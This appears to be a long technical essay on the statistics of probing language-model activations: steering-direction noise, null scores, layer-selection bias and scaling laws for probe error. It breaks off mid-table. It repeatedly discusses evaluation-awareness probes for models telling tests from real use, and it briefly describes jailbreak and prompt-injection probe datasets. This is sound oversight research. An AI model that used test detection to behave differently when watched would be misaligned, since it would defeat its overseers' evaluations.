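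Braun's data also suggest a quick way to estimate r without subsampling. Braun divided the length of each single-pair difference by the length of the averaged direction. With enough pairs, this ratio is typically about √(1 + r), so if single differences are about five times as long as their average, r is about 24.

### Why the difference shrinks as pairs are added

Adding pairs can change a direction's length as well as its angle. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 behaviours, including personality traits, personas such as a vegan or a pirate, and punctuation habits. They computed each direction as a difference of means at layer 15 and had GPT-4.1 score how strongly the answers showed the behaviour. As they added examples, the raw direction became shorter, yet steering improved. Directions from larger sets also allowed stronger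 steering before text quality collapsed. Their figure for this covers only the vegan persona.

The noise formula predicts that the difference will shrink as pairs are added even when the effect is constant, so the shrinkage need not mean that the effect is weakening. The expected length of an averaged difference is |μ|√(1 + r/n). With r = 25, the direction from 10 pairs is 1.87 times as long as the true difference and the direction from 100 pairs is 1.12 times as long, with noise accounting for all of the excess. Bas and Novak similarly attribute the shrinkage to regression to the mean.

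The same arithmetic may account for part of the tolerance for stronger steering. The steering coefficient multiplies the whole vector, so at an equal coefficient, the direction from 10 pairs would push the model about 1.7 times as far as the direction from 100. Most of that push would be noise. Scaling every direction to the same length first therefore makes comparisons between set sizes cleaner.

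Separation was also a poor guide to steering success across the 50 behaviours, with a correlation of −0.045, which is indistinguishable from zero. A large gap between the two sides of a small construction set is weak evidence that the direction is good.

### When one pair is enough

The number of pairs needed for a stable direction depends heavily on how much the pairs differ from one another. Noël placed identical task texts inside fixed framings. The direction from a single task text had a cosine of 0.9925 with the direction from the full set, and the directions from two separate halves of the task texts had a cosine of 0.9995 with each other.

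This is almost perfect convergence, but it is weak evidence about evaluation awareness. Every pair contains the same two framings, and the task text, the only thing that varies, mostly cancels in the subtraction, so the differences are nearly identical. When Noël changed the framings, the average cosine between directions fell to 0.3749. The result was similar with the last token alone as with averaging over all the tokens of a prompt, which might have let the framing dominate because of its length. With the last token, the cosines were 0.9835 within a framing combination and 0.3520 between combinations.

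Even the average cosine of 0.3749 overstates the agreement between directions, because some pairs of combinations share one of their two framings. Noël attributes 27.3 percent of the variance in direction to a part common to all combinations, 39.9 percent to the evaluation framing and 31.5 percent to the deployment framing. These shares imply that two directions with the same evaluation framing should have a cosine of about 0.67, and two with no framing in common only 0.27. Weighting the possible pairings by how often they occur among the 36 combinations reproduces the reported average. The shares also imply that a direction from one combination has a cosine of about 0.52 with the part common to all framings. Averaging over six evaluation framings and six deployment framings would raise that to about 0.83.

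Noël repeated the one-item measurement on the contrastive set that Manek released, whose questions vary in wording. The direction from a single item had a cosine of only 0.138 with the full direction, although directions from separate halves of the set still agreed at 0.931.

These two figures do not fit the simple noise formula. A cosine of 0.138 implies an r of about 70, and at that r the two halves, with about 100 pairs each, should agree at only about 0.6. One possible reason is that the set balances the answer letter between the two sides. The contrast between the letters is present at full strength in a single pair but cancels exactly in a half that is also balanced, while random noise averages out much more slowly.

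Noël reports a third case, a balanced set in which two items per class gave 0.892 of the final alignment, eight gave 0.970 and 102 gave 0.995. The formula with r = 0.5 gives nearly the same values. The table compares three constructions by how many pairs each would need to reach a cosine of 0.95 with its own true direction.

| Construction | Measured cosine | Implied r | Pairs needed for 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
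| Identical task texts in fixed framings (Noël) | 0.9925 with 1 item | 0.015 | 1 |
| Balanced set (Noël) | 0.892 with 2 items per class | 0.5 | 5 |
| Behaviour questions, dataset just reaching 0.95 (Braun) | 0.95 with 150 pairs | 24 | about 225 |

A low number in the last column can mean either that the property has a clear direction or that the pairs are repetitive. The cosine alone does not distinguish these, but a test with different wording can. Braun built directions for the same behaviours from seven types of prompt, which differed in whether they included instructions, worked examples or a final answer. The directions were clearly distinct, even though they steered about equally well overall. So a direction that has settled within one type of prompt is not the only one that works.

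A change of subject matter can have a similar effect. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) studied directions that separate factual from hallucinated answers in three models of seven to eight billion parameters. They split the questions of TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, into two groups by category and computed a direction from each. The two directions had an average cosine of 0.849, while directions from different datasets averaged about 0.12, although each dataset contained thousands of texts. In a small test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a probe on prepared pairs reached an AUROC of 0.943, but the difference-of-means direction from those pairs scored 0.477 on answers the model had written itself, a gap that more prepared pairs would not have closed.

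Generated examples can inflate the count in the same way as repeated framings. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained spam probes on 1 to 10 real spam messages plus additional ones written by GPT-4o mini. Doubling the number of messages this way raised the AUROC of the five best probes by 0.026 on average, about as much as doubling the number of real messages. Multiplying the number of messages by 10 or 20 with generated ones made the probes worse, especially when there were very few real messages. The researchers read the generated messages and found that some were highly similar. The probes had probably begun to learn the generator's style.

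### Probe types that change places

A study that compares two kinds of probe on one small set may favor the one that would do worse on a larger set. Lee and colleagues compared logistic regression on all of the roughly 4,000 numbers in an activation with a low-rank method, partial least squares discriminant analysis. The low-rank method classifies each activation by its position along a few directions, chosen for how strongly they vary with the label. The first direction is the difference of means. With three directions, the low-rank method did better at 200 labels or fewer, on average over six combinations of model and dataset, but full logistic regression did better from 500 labels on.

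The change came between 100 and 250 pairs. The evaluation-awareness recipe uses 203 pairs, which is within that range, so a comparison of probe types on a set of that size could favor either type.

The reversal happens because the two methods make different errors. A probe restricted to a few directions has little to estimate, so it needs few labels to get close to its best score, but it can't use information outside those directions. A full probe can use all the information, but it also fits noise when labels are few. The restriction lowers scores on the full datasets, where the difference of means alone reached an average AUROC of 0.834, compared with 0.941 for the low-rank method with five directions and 0.952 for logistic regression with a strong penalty on large weights. Extra pairs would make the difference of means more precise, but they would not raise its AUROC from 0.834 to 0.952.

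Most of that gap comes from the covariance of the activations. Lee and colleagues tested linear discriminant analysis, which corrects the difference of means for covariance, and pulled the estimated covariance toward a simpler form to limit its noise. This method reached an AUROC of 0.920, closing about 73 percent of the gap. A cruder correction, rescaling the activations to remove all the estimated covariance before fitting logistic regression, lowered that probe's AUROC from 0.952 to 0.790 because it amplified directions that were mostly noise. These datasets had between 4,135 and 20,000 texts, many more than a typical contrastive set.

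On instruction-tuned versions of the models, a stronger penalty alone raised logistic regression's score from 0.935 to 0.957. That gain is larger than the differences between many of the methods in the study, so a change in which of two probe types scores higher may partly reflect how well each one's settings suit the amount of data.

The point at which the order changes differs between properties. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) compares logistic regression with the difference of means using 400 training texts in models with 2,048 to 2,560 dimensions. Logistic regression was already ahead in 84 of 102 cases and tied in 17, but it scored exactly 1.0 on unseen texts in 67 percent of cases, so many of its wins were by tiny margins near the maximum. Linear discriminant analysis, which gave nearly the same results as logistic regression, beat the difference of means by 0.002 in the 54 easy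 cases and by 0.117 in the 22 hard ones. The choice of probe therefore mattered mainly for the hard concepts, which a count of wins does not show.

The best way to assemble a training set can also depend on its size. Tyagi and Heimersheim tested whether a probe with few positive examples should be trained on an equal number of negative examples or on all the available ones. They used examples that were not matched pairs, with 1,750 negatives for spam detection on Gemma 2 9B and 340 for detecting dishonest answers on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct.

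With 1 to 10 positive examples, using all the negative examples raised the AUROC of the five best probes by an average of 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for dishonesty. With 50 to 150 positive examples, the gains were 0.000 and 0.007. On text messages instead of emails, using all the negatives raised AUROC by 0.012 with few positive examples and lowered it by 0.011 with more. The text-message differences are small enough to be noise, but the main benefit shrank in both tasks as the number of positive examples grew. For contrastive pairs, this suggests that adding unmatched texts to the more plentiful side may help a very small set and make little difference to a larger one.

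*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) found no advantage on small samples for probes built on sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a network that re-expresses an activation as a small number of active features from a large dictionary. Since many of these features correspond to recognisable concepts, a probe that uses only a few of them might be expected to need fewer examples. The study covered 113 classification datasets on Gemma 2 9B and 20 training sizes from 2 to 1,024 examples.

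For each dataset and size, the researchers used validation data to choose the best of five ordinary methods, then repeated the choice with autoencoder probes included. Adding the autoencoder probes gave no meaningful average improvement at any size, even though they were chosen for up to 40 of the datasets. This design tests whether they add anything to a good set of alternatives, which is harder than beating one baseline. It also guards against picking a winner on the test data. It does not rule out reversals between the five ordinary methods.

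### Learning curves and description length

The simplest way to check whether a conclusion holds at more than one training-set size is to plot the whole learning curve. A researcher with 200 pairs can fit each probe on random subsets of 10, 20, 50, 100 and 150 pairs and score them all on the same held-out pairs. If two curves cross or are converging at the largest size, the researcher can't tell from these data which probe is better. The researcher needs to draw several random subsets at each size, because a single draw of 10 pairs can be unusually good or bad. The spread in scores becomes misleadingly small at the largest sizes, because the subsets contain mostly the same pairs.

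Description length condenses the curve into one number. Voita and Titov (2020) proposed it in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* as a replacement for probe accuracy. It measures how few bits a sender needs to transmit the labels of a set of texts to a receiver who already has the texts. If a probe gives the correct label a probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits, so confident, correct predictions shorten the message. An even guess between two labels takes one bit, and a correct prediction at 90 percent confidence takes 0.15.

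The version called the online code works in blocks:

1. The sender transmits the first block of labels without a probe, at one bit per label if there are two classes.
2. Sender and receiver both train the same probe on the labels transmitted so far.
3. The sender uses that probe to encode the next block, and they repeat the second and third steps until all the labels have been sent.

The total number of bits is the description length. A probe that learns from few examples needs fewer bits for the early blocks, so the total is closely related to the area under the learning curve. Voita and Titov used blocks ending at 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 percent and so on up to 100 percent of the data. As in cross-validation, both texts of a contrastive pair should stay in the same block. A difference-of-means score is not a probability, so it must first be converted to one, for example by a logistic regression with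 that score as its only input.

An invented example with 400 labels shows how the sum works. Probe A learns quickly, while probe B learns slowly but ends up better.

| Labels | Bits per label, probe A | Bits per label, probe B |
|---|---|---|
| 1–25 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 26–50 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 51–100 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 101–200 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 201–400 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Total bits | 175 | 185 |

On the last block alone, probe B is better. On description length, probe A is better, because the total includes the cost of learning.

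Voita and Titov tested the measure on ELMo, an early language model, with about 950,000 words labelled by part of speech. As a control, they gave every distinct word a random label that the probe could learn only by memorising it. On the model's word-embedding layer, the probe was more accurate on the random labels (96.3 percent) than on the real ones (93.7 percent), which would suggest that the layer represents the random labels better than parts of speech. But the description length was shorter for the real labels (173 kilobits) than for the random ones (302 kilobits). Across ten settings of the probe's size and depth, accuracy was higher for the random labels in eight, while the description length was shorter for the real labels in all ten.

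In this case, scoring the probe only at the full size of a large dataset gave a misleading answer. With enough labels, a flexible probe can memorise almost anything, so real and random labels differ in how many examples the probe needs to learn them. Earlier researchers had obtained sensible comparisons by cutting the training data or shrinking the probe. Description length accounts for both the amount of data and the size of the probe, so researchers don't have to choose how much to reduce either.

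The ranking by description length still depends on the number of labels. In the invented example, if another 400 labels are added and each probe encodes them at the same rate as its last block, the totals become 295 bits for probe A and 265 for probe B, which reverses the order. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) raised this objection in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* and found such reversals in real data. They compared three ways of representing images of handwritten digits. With 60 labelled images, features from a network trained to compress and reconstruct the digits had the shortest description length, 94 against 123 for features from a network trained on photographs. With 31,936 images, the photograph features had the shortest, 2,165 against 4,898. At 60 images, none of the three representations supported good predictions, but both accuracy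 and description length still produced a ranking.

Their alternative is to choose a level of performance and measure how much data a probe needs to reach it. The ε sample complexity is the smallest number of training examples at which a probe's expected loss falls to a chosen level ε. With ε at 0.1, the probe on photograph features needed 3,395 images and the probe on raw pixels needed 31,936, while the probe on reconstruction features had not reached the target when the data ran out. With only 60 images, the measure showed only that all three needed more than 60. A related measure, surplus description length, adds up only the loss above ε and also gives a lower bound when the data run out.

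The sample-complexity version is easy to use with a small contrastive set because Whitney and colleagues allow the target to be an accuracy instead of a loss. A researcher could decide in advance that a useful probe must reach 90 percent, then report that one probe needs 80 pairs and another more than 200. The target must be achievable given the probe's error floor. The evidence for these measures comes mostly from datasets far larger than a few hundred pairs. Whitney and colleagues warn that description length varies considerably with the order of the examples on small sets, so a study with 200 pairs would need to average it over many random orders.

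The same problem affects comparisons between layers. When Whitney and colleagues repeated the part-of-speech task on ELMo, the embedding layer had the shortest description length at 461 labels, but the layer above it had the shortest at 474,838. No layer had reached the target loss of 0.1 at 461 labels. The layer above the embeddings needed about 238,000 labels to reach it, and the embedding layer had not reached it even with 474,838.

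## Experiments on the ranking of layers

With a few hundred contrastive pairs, drawing a new sample of the same size can change which layer ranks first, even if the best score stays almost the same.

### Why the peak layer moves more than its score

A smooth curve is almost flat near its maximum, so small errors in the scores can move the peak layer a long way. If the true best layer is ℓ* and its score is s*, the scores around it are roughly

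s(ℓ) = s* − c(ℓ − ℓ*)²

where c is larger for a sharper peak. If an experiment can't distinguish scores that differ by less than a margin m, it can't distinguish the best layer from any layer up to √(m/c) places away.

In an invented example, a model has 28 layers and its probe has a true AUROC of 0.80 at the best layer and 0.79 five layers away, so c is 0.0004. With 200 scoring items per class and a correlation of 0.9 between the errors in two layers' scores, the margin on a difference between layers is about 0.02. The experiment cannot distinguish the best layer from the seven on either side of it, a band that covers just over half the network. Picking the wrong layer in that band lowers AUROC by at most 0.02. Using four times as many items would halve the margin but still leave five layers on either side indistinguishable from the best. Halving the band would take sixteen times as many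 items.

Real curves can be this flat. In the hallucination study by Lee and colleagues, the best layer of Qwen2.5-7B on TruthfulQA was layer 18, with an AUROC of 0.943, and layers 17 to 21 all scored above 0.93. Always using the middle layer gave an average AUROC of 0.941 across nine combinations of model and dataset, 0.011 less than using the best layer for each. The exact layer therefore hardly matters to someone building a detector, but it does matter when a study reports the best layer as a finding.

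The peak can also jump a long way if the curve has two humps. In *Character Information in Language Models*, Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) probed 16 models for properties such as the last letter of a word. When the prompt asked for the last letter, a first hump appeared at about 10 percent of the network's depth and was similar in every model. A second hump came after the halfway point and was much stronger in larger models. Once the second hump outgrows the first, the peak layer jumps from early to late, although neither hump has moved.

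### The null score of a best layer

Searching many layers for the best one also raises the score of a direction that means nothing. If a direction has no relation to the labels, its AUROC on n₊ positive and n₋ negative items varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of

√((n₊ + n₋ + 1)/(12 n₊ n₋))

as Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, note in their analysis of probes for social bias. This gives 0.029 for 200 items per class and 0.092 for 20. In studies that report only the distance from 0.5, chance deviations in either direction help the search.

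Neighbouring layers give similar scores, so searching 28 layers adds less than 28 independent tries would. As a simple model, suppose the layers form seven groups of four, with identical scores within a group and unrelated scores between groups. The largest deviation among seven unrelated scores averages 1.72 standard deviations, compared with 0.80 for one score and 2.30 for 28. The table gives the resulting average AUROC of a meaningless direction.

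| Layers searched | 20 items per class | 200 items per class |
|---|---|---|
| One layer fixed in advance | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| 28 layers in seven groups | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| 28 unrelated layers | 0.71 | 0.57 |

These figures account only for chance in which scoring items were drawn. A meaningless direction can also score above 0.5 because the two classes differ in some other way, and adding items does not reduce this effect. On the 400 items of stages_oversight, Noël predicted the label with an AUROC of 0.993 from counts of 725 words, without using a language model. Words such as "choice" indicated testing items, while "write" and "message" were among those that indicated real requests. Activations reflect wording in many directions, so almost any direction picks up some of the difference. Arbitrary directions averaged 0.599 at a single layer, far above the 0.52 that chance alone would give.

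A researcher can measure the null score for a particular set of pairs by permuting their labels:

1. For each pair, flip a coin to decide which text counts as positive. The direction becomes θ = (1/n) Σᵢ sᵢ[a(xᵢ⁺) − a(xᵢ⁻)], where each sᵢ is +1 or −1 at random.
2. Compute this direction at every layer. Using the same coin flips for all layers keeps the layers as correlated as they were in the real experiment.
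3. Score every layer on the unchanged scoring set and record the best score.
4. Repeat this a few hundred times and see where the real score falls among the results.

Flipping the pairs removes only the meaning of the contrast and leaves the wording differences in place. Shuffling the labels of the scoring items instead would break every link between the activations and the labels, including the link through wording, and the null score would fall back to roughly the level in the table.

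Noël ran the pair-flipping test on the contrastive set that Manek released, with 200 draws for each of four Qwen 2.5 models. The released notebook formats the prompts in two ways and does not record which one produced the published scores, so he tested both. Measured as distance from 0.5, the average null score was 70 to 116 percent of the published score.

Qwen 2.5 7B had a published AUROC of 0.690, while the null averaged 0.720 with one format and 0.703 with the other. The smallest model, with half a billion parameters, had a published AUROC of 0.711, which was 2.07 standard deviations above the null with one format and 0.18 with the other. No model scored at least two standard deviations above its null with both formats. The models may still represent the difference between a test and ordinary use, but these scores are weak evidence that they do.

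The null also depends on how similar the layers are. Noël tried a second null made of random vectors whose correlation between neighbouring layers matched the real directions' 0.89. On his own directions, six of seven models scored below this null, but only three scored below the label-permuted one. Over several layers, the random vectors lose their similarity faster than the real directions do, which gives the search more independent tries and a higher best score. The label-permuted null is safer because it keeps the correlations between layers at every distance.

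The standard formula can replace permutation only if the scores are independent and the probe was fixed beforehand. In simulations with no signal, Hai and Li found that cross-validation made the scores vary 17 to 31 percent more than the formula predicts, because the probes for different folds share training texts. Testing 24 combinations at a nominal 5 percent level then produced at least one false positive in 83 to 95 percent of cases. A study that tests each layer separately runs a similar risk, although correlation between the layers reduces it.

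### Does the peak move as models grow?

In June 2026, Manek reported that evaluation awareness is easiest to read from late layers in small models and from early layers in large ones. The experiment used the 203 construction pairs and 400 scoring items described earlier. The table gives each model's best score and the relative depth of the layer that produced it.

| Model | Peak AUROC | Relative depth of the peak |
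|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.711 | 0.330 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.791 | 0.960 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.792 | 0.970 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.690 | 0.560 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.754 | 0.021 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.730 | 0.031 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.756 | 0.885 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.660 | 0.976 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.586 | 0.304 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.873 | 0.375 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.694 | 0.430 |

Qwen's 3B and 32B models peak at opposite ends of the network. The largest Gemma model also peaks much earlier than the two smaller ones. The smallest Qwen model does not fit this pattern, and Manek found no such shift in the two Llama models, which are close in size.

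Manek suggested that small models detect a test from local cues that become readable only after much processing, while large models encode it more abstractly, as a property of the whole prompt. If large models detect a test in their first layers, making the tasks more complex may do little to hide the test, and test designers would have to make the prompts more realistic.

The published depths have no margins of error. Noël estimated their stability by resampling the items and finding the best layer again in each resample. The best layer moved across a median of 26 percent of the layers and a maximum of 83 percent. In the least stable case, 11 different layers ranked first in at least one resample, while in the most stable case the same layer ranked first every time. For Qwen 2.5 7B, whose peak falls between the early and late peaks in the table, the best layer moved across more than a third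 of the network.

Noël contrasts this with the peak AUROC, which varied only from 0.675 to 0.873. The upper figure equals the published score of Llama 3.2 1B, so this range probably includes differences between models and overstates how much one model's score varies.

The bootstrap shows that this experiment does not determine each model's peak depth precisely, so the data do not support a trend line through 11 exact depths. It does not rule out a shift with model size, however. The 3B and 32B peaks are 94 percent of the network apart, which is more than any peak moved under resampling (at most 83 percent) and far more than the typical peak did. The contrast between these two models is real for this direction and scoring set if both peaks are stable under resampling, but it could be mostly chance if either moved by close to 83 percent. Settling this requires the distribution of peak layers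 for each model. Noël likewise concludes that the depth may well shift with size, but that the position of a maximum is too imprecise to show it.

The number of models limits the claim even without any error in the depths. Across the six Qwen models, the rank correlation between size and published depth is −0.54, and a random ordering of six models produces one at least that strong about 30 percent of the time. (Whether the peak score itself rises or falls with size is a separate dispute.)

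The early peaks are also hard to interpret. Manek numbers the layers from one and records the activation that enters each layer. Qwen 2.5 14B has 48 layers, so a depth of 0.021 is the first layer. The activation entering it is each token's fixed vector, before the model has combined any words. The direction comes from the answer letters alone, so here it can contain only the difference between the vectors for "A" and "B", or rounding error if the letters were perfectly balanced. An item's score is then an average over its tokens, regardless of their order.

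An AUROC of 0.754 from such a direction must come from vocabulary, which separates the scoring items almost perfectly, rather than from an abstract property of the whole prompt. The 32B model peaks at the second layer, after one round of processing, so a similar explanation is plausible but less certain. A depth shift could therefore be reproducible and still be weak evidence of where large models recognise a test.

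### How much choosing the layer inflates a score

A simple way to measure the inflation is to compare the best test score of any layer with the test score of the layer that did best on separate validation data. Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026) did this in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* for six networks trained on EEG (recordings of the brain's electrical activity). They fitted probes at several stages of each network, both with its trained weights and with random weights, on three datasets, and made the comparison for each of the 36 combinations.

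Choosing the layer on the test data raised the score by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 at most. In 9 of the 36 combinations, it also led to the false finding that an intermediate layer beat the final one. In those combinations, the intermediate layer chosen on the validation data scored more than 0.01 below the final layer. For the network LuMamba on a dataset of Alzheimer's patients, the intermediate layer scored 0.006 above the final layer when chosen on the test data and 0.139 below it when chosen on the validation data.

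The advantage remained in 11 combinations. The largest, 0.202, was for the researchers' own network, but the same network with random weights had one of 0.183. Most of that advantage therefore came from the network's design rather than from anything it had learned.

Averaging the study's results by dataset shows how strongly the inflation depends on the amount of data.

| Dataset | Validation recordings | Test recordings | Average inflation |
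|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 157 | 159 | 0.075 |
| Imagined movement, four classes | 1,152 | 1,152 | 0.016 |
| Imagined movement, two classes | 520 | 2,600 | 0.011 |

The datasets also differ in other ways. The 159 test recordings in the smallest one come from only four people, so they contain less independent information than recordings from 159 different people would. The average inflation of 0.034 combines two errors, because the best test score is too high by luck and the comparison score is somewhat low when selection on a small validation set yields a poor layer. The best test score therefore overstates the true best layer's score by less than 0.034 on average.

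Language-model studies with more data found less inflation. Acharya and colleagues probed 12 evenly spaced layers on 11 tasks, with about 800 examples per task. The best layer's accuracy was 0.001 to 0.019 higher across tasks than that of a layer chosen on other folds, and the gap was no larger in deeper models. Their estimate may be slightly too low, because the probes used to choose a layer were trained partly on the fold later used to test it.

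Lee and colleagues had thousands of examples per dataset. They chose five layers using only the training data and averaged the five probes' predictions. This gave an average AUROC of 0.954, slightly more than the 0.952 of the best single layer picked in hindsight. Averaging helps a little, so the comparison doesn't directly measure how much picking a layer in hindsight inflates AUROC, but it makes a large inflation unlikely.

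Picking the best layer also inflates the score of a real signal less than that of a meaningless direction. In the invented 28-layer model, the 15 nearly tied layers share most of their error because they score the same items in similar ways. Only the unshared error can favour one layer over another, and it raises the best layer's score by at most about 0.012. The meaningless direction gained 0.05 with the same 400 items. An inflation of 0.01 on a strong probe therefore doesn't justify skipping the null score.

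### A ranking that held with 20 prompts

Some rankings of layers are stable with very little data. *No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026) studied which layers of a language model are redundant, without using probes. The test copies one layer's weights over another's and measures how much the model's next-word predictions change. If the predictions barely change, the two layers do nearly the same job.

Garcia ranked the 23 pairs of adjacent layers in GPT-2 Medium by similarity, using subsets of prompts, and compared these rankings with the ranking from all 500. The rank correlation was 0.949 with 20 prompts and 0.993 with 100. With 50 prompts, the five most similar pairs were the same as in the full set, and the first-ranked pair never changed. The 20 prompts are also among the 500, but they are too small a share of them to account for much of the 0.949 correlation.

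This stability probably has two causes. First, the model makes a prediction at each of a prompt's 64 tokens, so 20 prompts provide more than a thousand measurements, although these are not independent. Second, the effects of swapping layers can differ greatly in size. On another set of prompts, the divergence was below 0.10 for 22 of the 23 pairs and 2.60 for the pair at the start of the network.

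A high rank correlation over all pairs of layers is also easier to reach than agreement on the most similar pair. When Garcia used 100 varied prompts, including code, dialogue and poetry, the most similar pair was the fourth and fifth layers, counting from zero. With 500 passages of encyclopedia prose, it was the first and second. The two sets gave broadly similar rankings, but adding more encyclopedia prose would not have revealed that they disagreed about the top pair. Similarly, a probing study with few contrastive pairs may be right that middle layers beat early ones but wrong about which layer is best.

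### When every layer scores near 1

A ranking can also fail because the pairs are too easy. Hai and Li tested six models on sentences that differed only in a marker of gender, race, religion or age, such as "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor". The AUROC was 1.000 for all 24 combinations of model and attribute. They scanned every layer in only two of the models, GPT-2 Small and BERT-base, and the score was close to 1 throughout both.

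Their theory explains why such scores contain so little information. If s is the distance between the two classes in units of the spread within them, and the activations are normally distributed, the best possible AUROC is Φ(s/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. At s = 4 this is already 0.998. The measured distances ranged from about 8 to 40, so the scores did not reflect a fivefold difference in separation. More pairs of the same kind would only confirm that the layers are tied. Software that returns the first of several equal maxima would then report an early peak layer purely because of its tie-breaking rule.

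To bring the scores down from near the maximum, Hai and Li diluted the data so that only 30 percent of the texts had a marker and the rest were neutral. With 300 texts, the scores fell to between 0.67 and 0.73 and began to differ between layers. The last layer always scored below the best one, by 0.009 to 0.060. In five of eight combinations of model and attribute, the best layer was the first or second.

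Even this ranking depends on the sample size. If a share α of the texts has the marker, the highest possible AUROC is

α²Φ(s/√2) + 2α(1 − α)Φ(s/(2√2)) + (1 − α)²/2

For α = 0.3 and any large s, this is about 0.755. If the classes are that far apart at every layer, all the layers have the same upper limit, and the differences between their scores reflect how well a probe learns from 300 noisy texts. With more texts, the layers would converge on the same score.

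Using more varied pairs can also reveal differences between layers. When a language model paraphrased the sentences, the gender distance in Qwen2.5-7B fell from 8.3 to 2.8 and the AUROC fell to 0.984, just far enough below the maximum of 1 for differences to appear. If the easy pairs have to be kept, researchers can instead compare how many pairs it takes at each layer to reach a fixed score.

### Choosing a layer without using the test data

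Nested cross-validation gives a fair score for a procedure that includes choosing a layer. It uses two levels of folds:

1. Divide the pairs into, say, five outer folds and set one aside.
2. Run an ordinary cross-validation on the other four at every layer, and choose the layer with the best average score.
3. Fit a new probe at that layer on all four folds and score it once on the fold set aside.
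4. Repeat for each outer fold, then average the five scores.

Nested cross-validation with five outer folds, five inner folds and 28 layers takes 700 small fits to choose the layers and five more to score them. The outer fold must not be used to fit the probes or choose the layer. Acharya and colleagues did not meet this requirement because they used the same set of folds for both levels.

A simpler version is enough for the evaluation-awareness recipe, because its direction comes from a separate construction set. The researcher can choose the layer on half of the 400 scoring items, score it on the other half, then swap the halves and average the two scores. Each score is noisier than one computed on all 400 items, but neither is inflated by choosing the layer on the same items used to score it.

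Nested cross-validation corrects the score but does not make the choice of layer more stable. If the five outer folds choose layers 9, 17, 18, 18 and 26, the average score is still a fair estimate of how well the whole procedure performs, but no single layer can be called the peak. Agreement between folds is weaker evidence for a peak than it seems, because any two of the five training sets share three quarters of their pairs.

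Noël recommends reporting the distribution of peak layers instead of only the most frequent one. For the contrastive recipe, this means resampling whole construction pairs as well as scoring items, rebuilding the direction at every layer, and recording which layer scores highest. Resampling only the scoring items leaves out the noise in the direction. The result might be that the peak fell in layers 15 to 22 in 90 percent of resamples. This range can still be too narrow if the true curve is flat, because the chance peak in the original data carries over to every resample.

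Noël initially recommended dropping the first and last layers from the search to avoid odd peaks at the edges. He withdrew the advice after a test on framings he had not used to form it showed no clear improvement in how reliably the score separates models.

Researchers can test whether a signal moves through the network without identifying a peak layer. Acharya and colleagues compared scores in fixed parts of the network and found that the extra accuracy from asking about a letter grew with model size in the second half of the layers but not in the first quarter. For evaluation awareness, a researcher could subtract the average AUROC in the first quarter of each model's layers from that in the last quarter, then bootstrap the difference. If the claimed shift is real, the difference should be positive in the small models and negative in the large ones. Because it averages over many layers,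 this measure would depend much less on which of several near-equal layers happens to score highest.

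## Experiments that vary the number of labels and the size of the model together

Comparisons across model sizes usually give every model the same texts and the same number of labels. But with 200 pairs, the probe on one model may be close to its error floor while the probe on another is barely better than chance. The difference between their scores then reflects both what the models represent and how quickly each probe improves with more labels. Separating these effects requires varying the number of labels and the size of the model together.

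### A grid of labels and models

In an experiment published in October 2026, Wu and Wei varied both the number of labels and the size of the model. They probed 20 base models (models not trained to follow instructions) from five families. Qwen2.5 has seven sizes, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and the other families (Qwen3.5, Gemma-4, Ministral-3 and OLMo-3) have two to four each. They trained each probe at ten label counts between 32 and one million, with three random draws of training texts at each count. The scoring sets have 36,000 items, so the random choice of items shifts an AUROC by only about 0.004, compared with 0.04 for the 400 items of a typical small study.

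All six datasets consist of contrastive pairs. Besides the truth and harmful-request sets described earlier, there are four others:

- In the sycophancy set, a user makes a true or a false claim and the assistant agrees with it in the same words.
- The policy set shows the same content twice, once with a rule that it breaks and once with a rule that it does not.
- The jailbreak set places a harmful request and its harmless twin inside the same text, which pushes a model to ignore its restrictions.
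- The prompt-injection set hides the two requests in the same e-mail, web page or other data that an AI agent might read.

The experiment compares two kinds of probe. The last-token probe is a logistic regression on the activation of the final token at one layer. The other probe, CC++, uses the activations from every layer, scores every token and takes the highest smoothed score as the text's score. On Qwen2.5-7B, the last-token probe has 3,584 weights and CC++ has 100,352.

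### The size law and the label law

With a million labels, the error of the CC++ probe on the truth set fell from 0.18 for the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 0.056 for the largest. The seven errors lie close to a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, which means that they follow a power law:

E(N) = A N^(−α)

Here N is the number of parameters in billions. For these seven models A is 0.15 and α is 0.22, so doubling the model's size multiplies the error by 2^(−0.22), or 0.86. The law describes the error floor, which in practice is the error after a million labels.

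The label law describes how the error falls from chance, 0.5, to that floor as the number of labels D grows:

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) × B/(B + D√N)

The last factor is the share of the distance from chance to the floor that the probe still has to cover. It equals one half when D = B/√N. Wu and Wei first fitted this halfway point separately for each of seven models and found 8,200 labels at 0.5 billion parameters and 240 at 72 billion. On logarithmic axes, the halfway points fell with model size at a slope of −0.51, so Wu and Wei used a square root and replaced the seven values with a single constant, B = 3,400.

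According to these laws, a larger model has a lower floor, and its probe reaches that floor with fewer labels. A study that uses the same number of labels for every model measures these two advantages combined.

### What a fixed number of labels does to a size trend

The table gives the errors the laws predict for three model sizes. The last column gives the exponent a researcher would estimate from the smallest and largest models alone, by dividing the logarithm of the ratio of their errors by the logarithm of the ratio of their sizes.

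| Labels | 0.5B | 7B | 72B | Apparent exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
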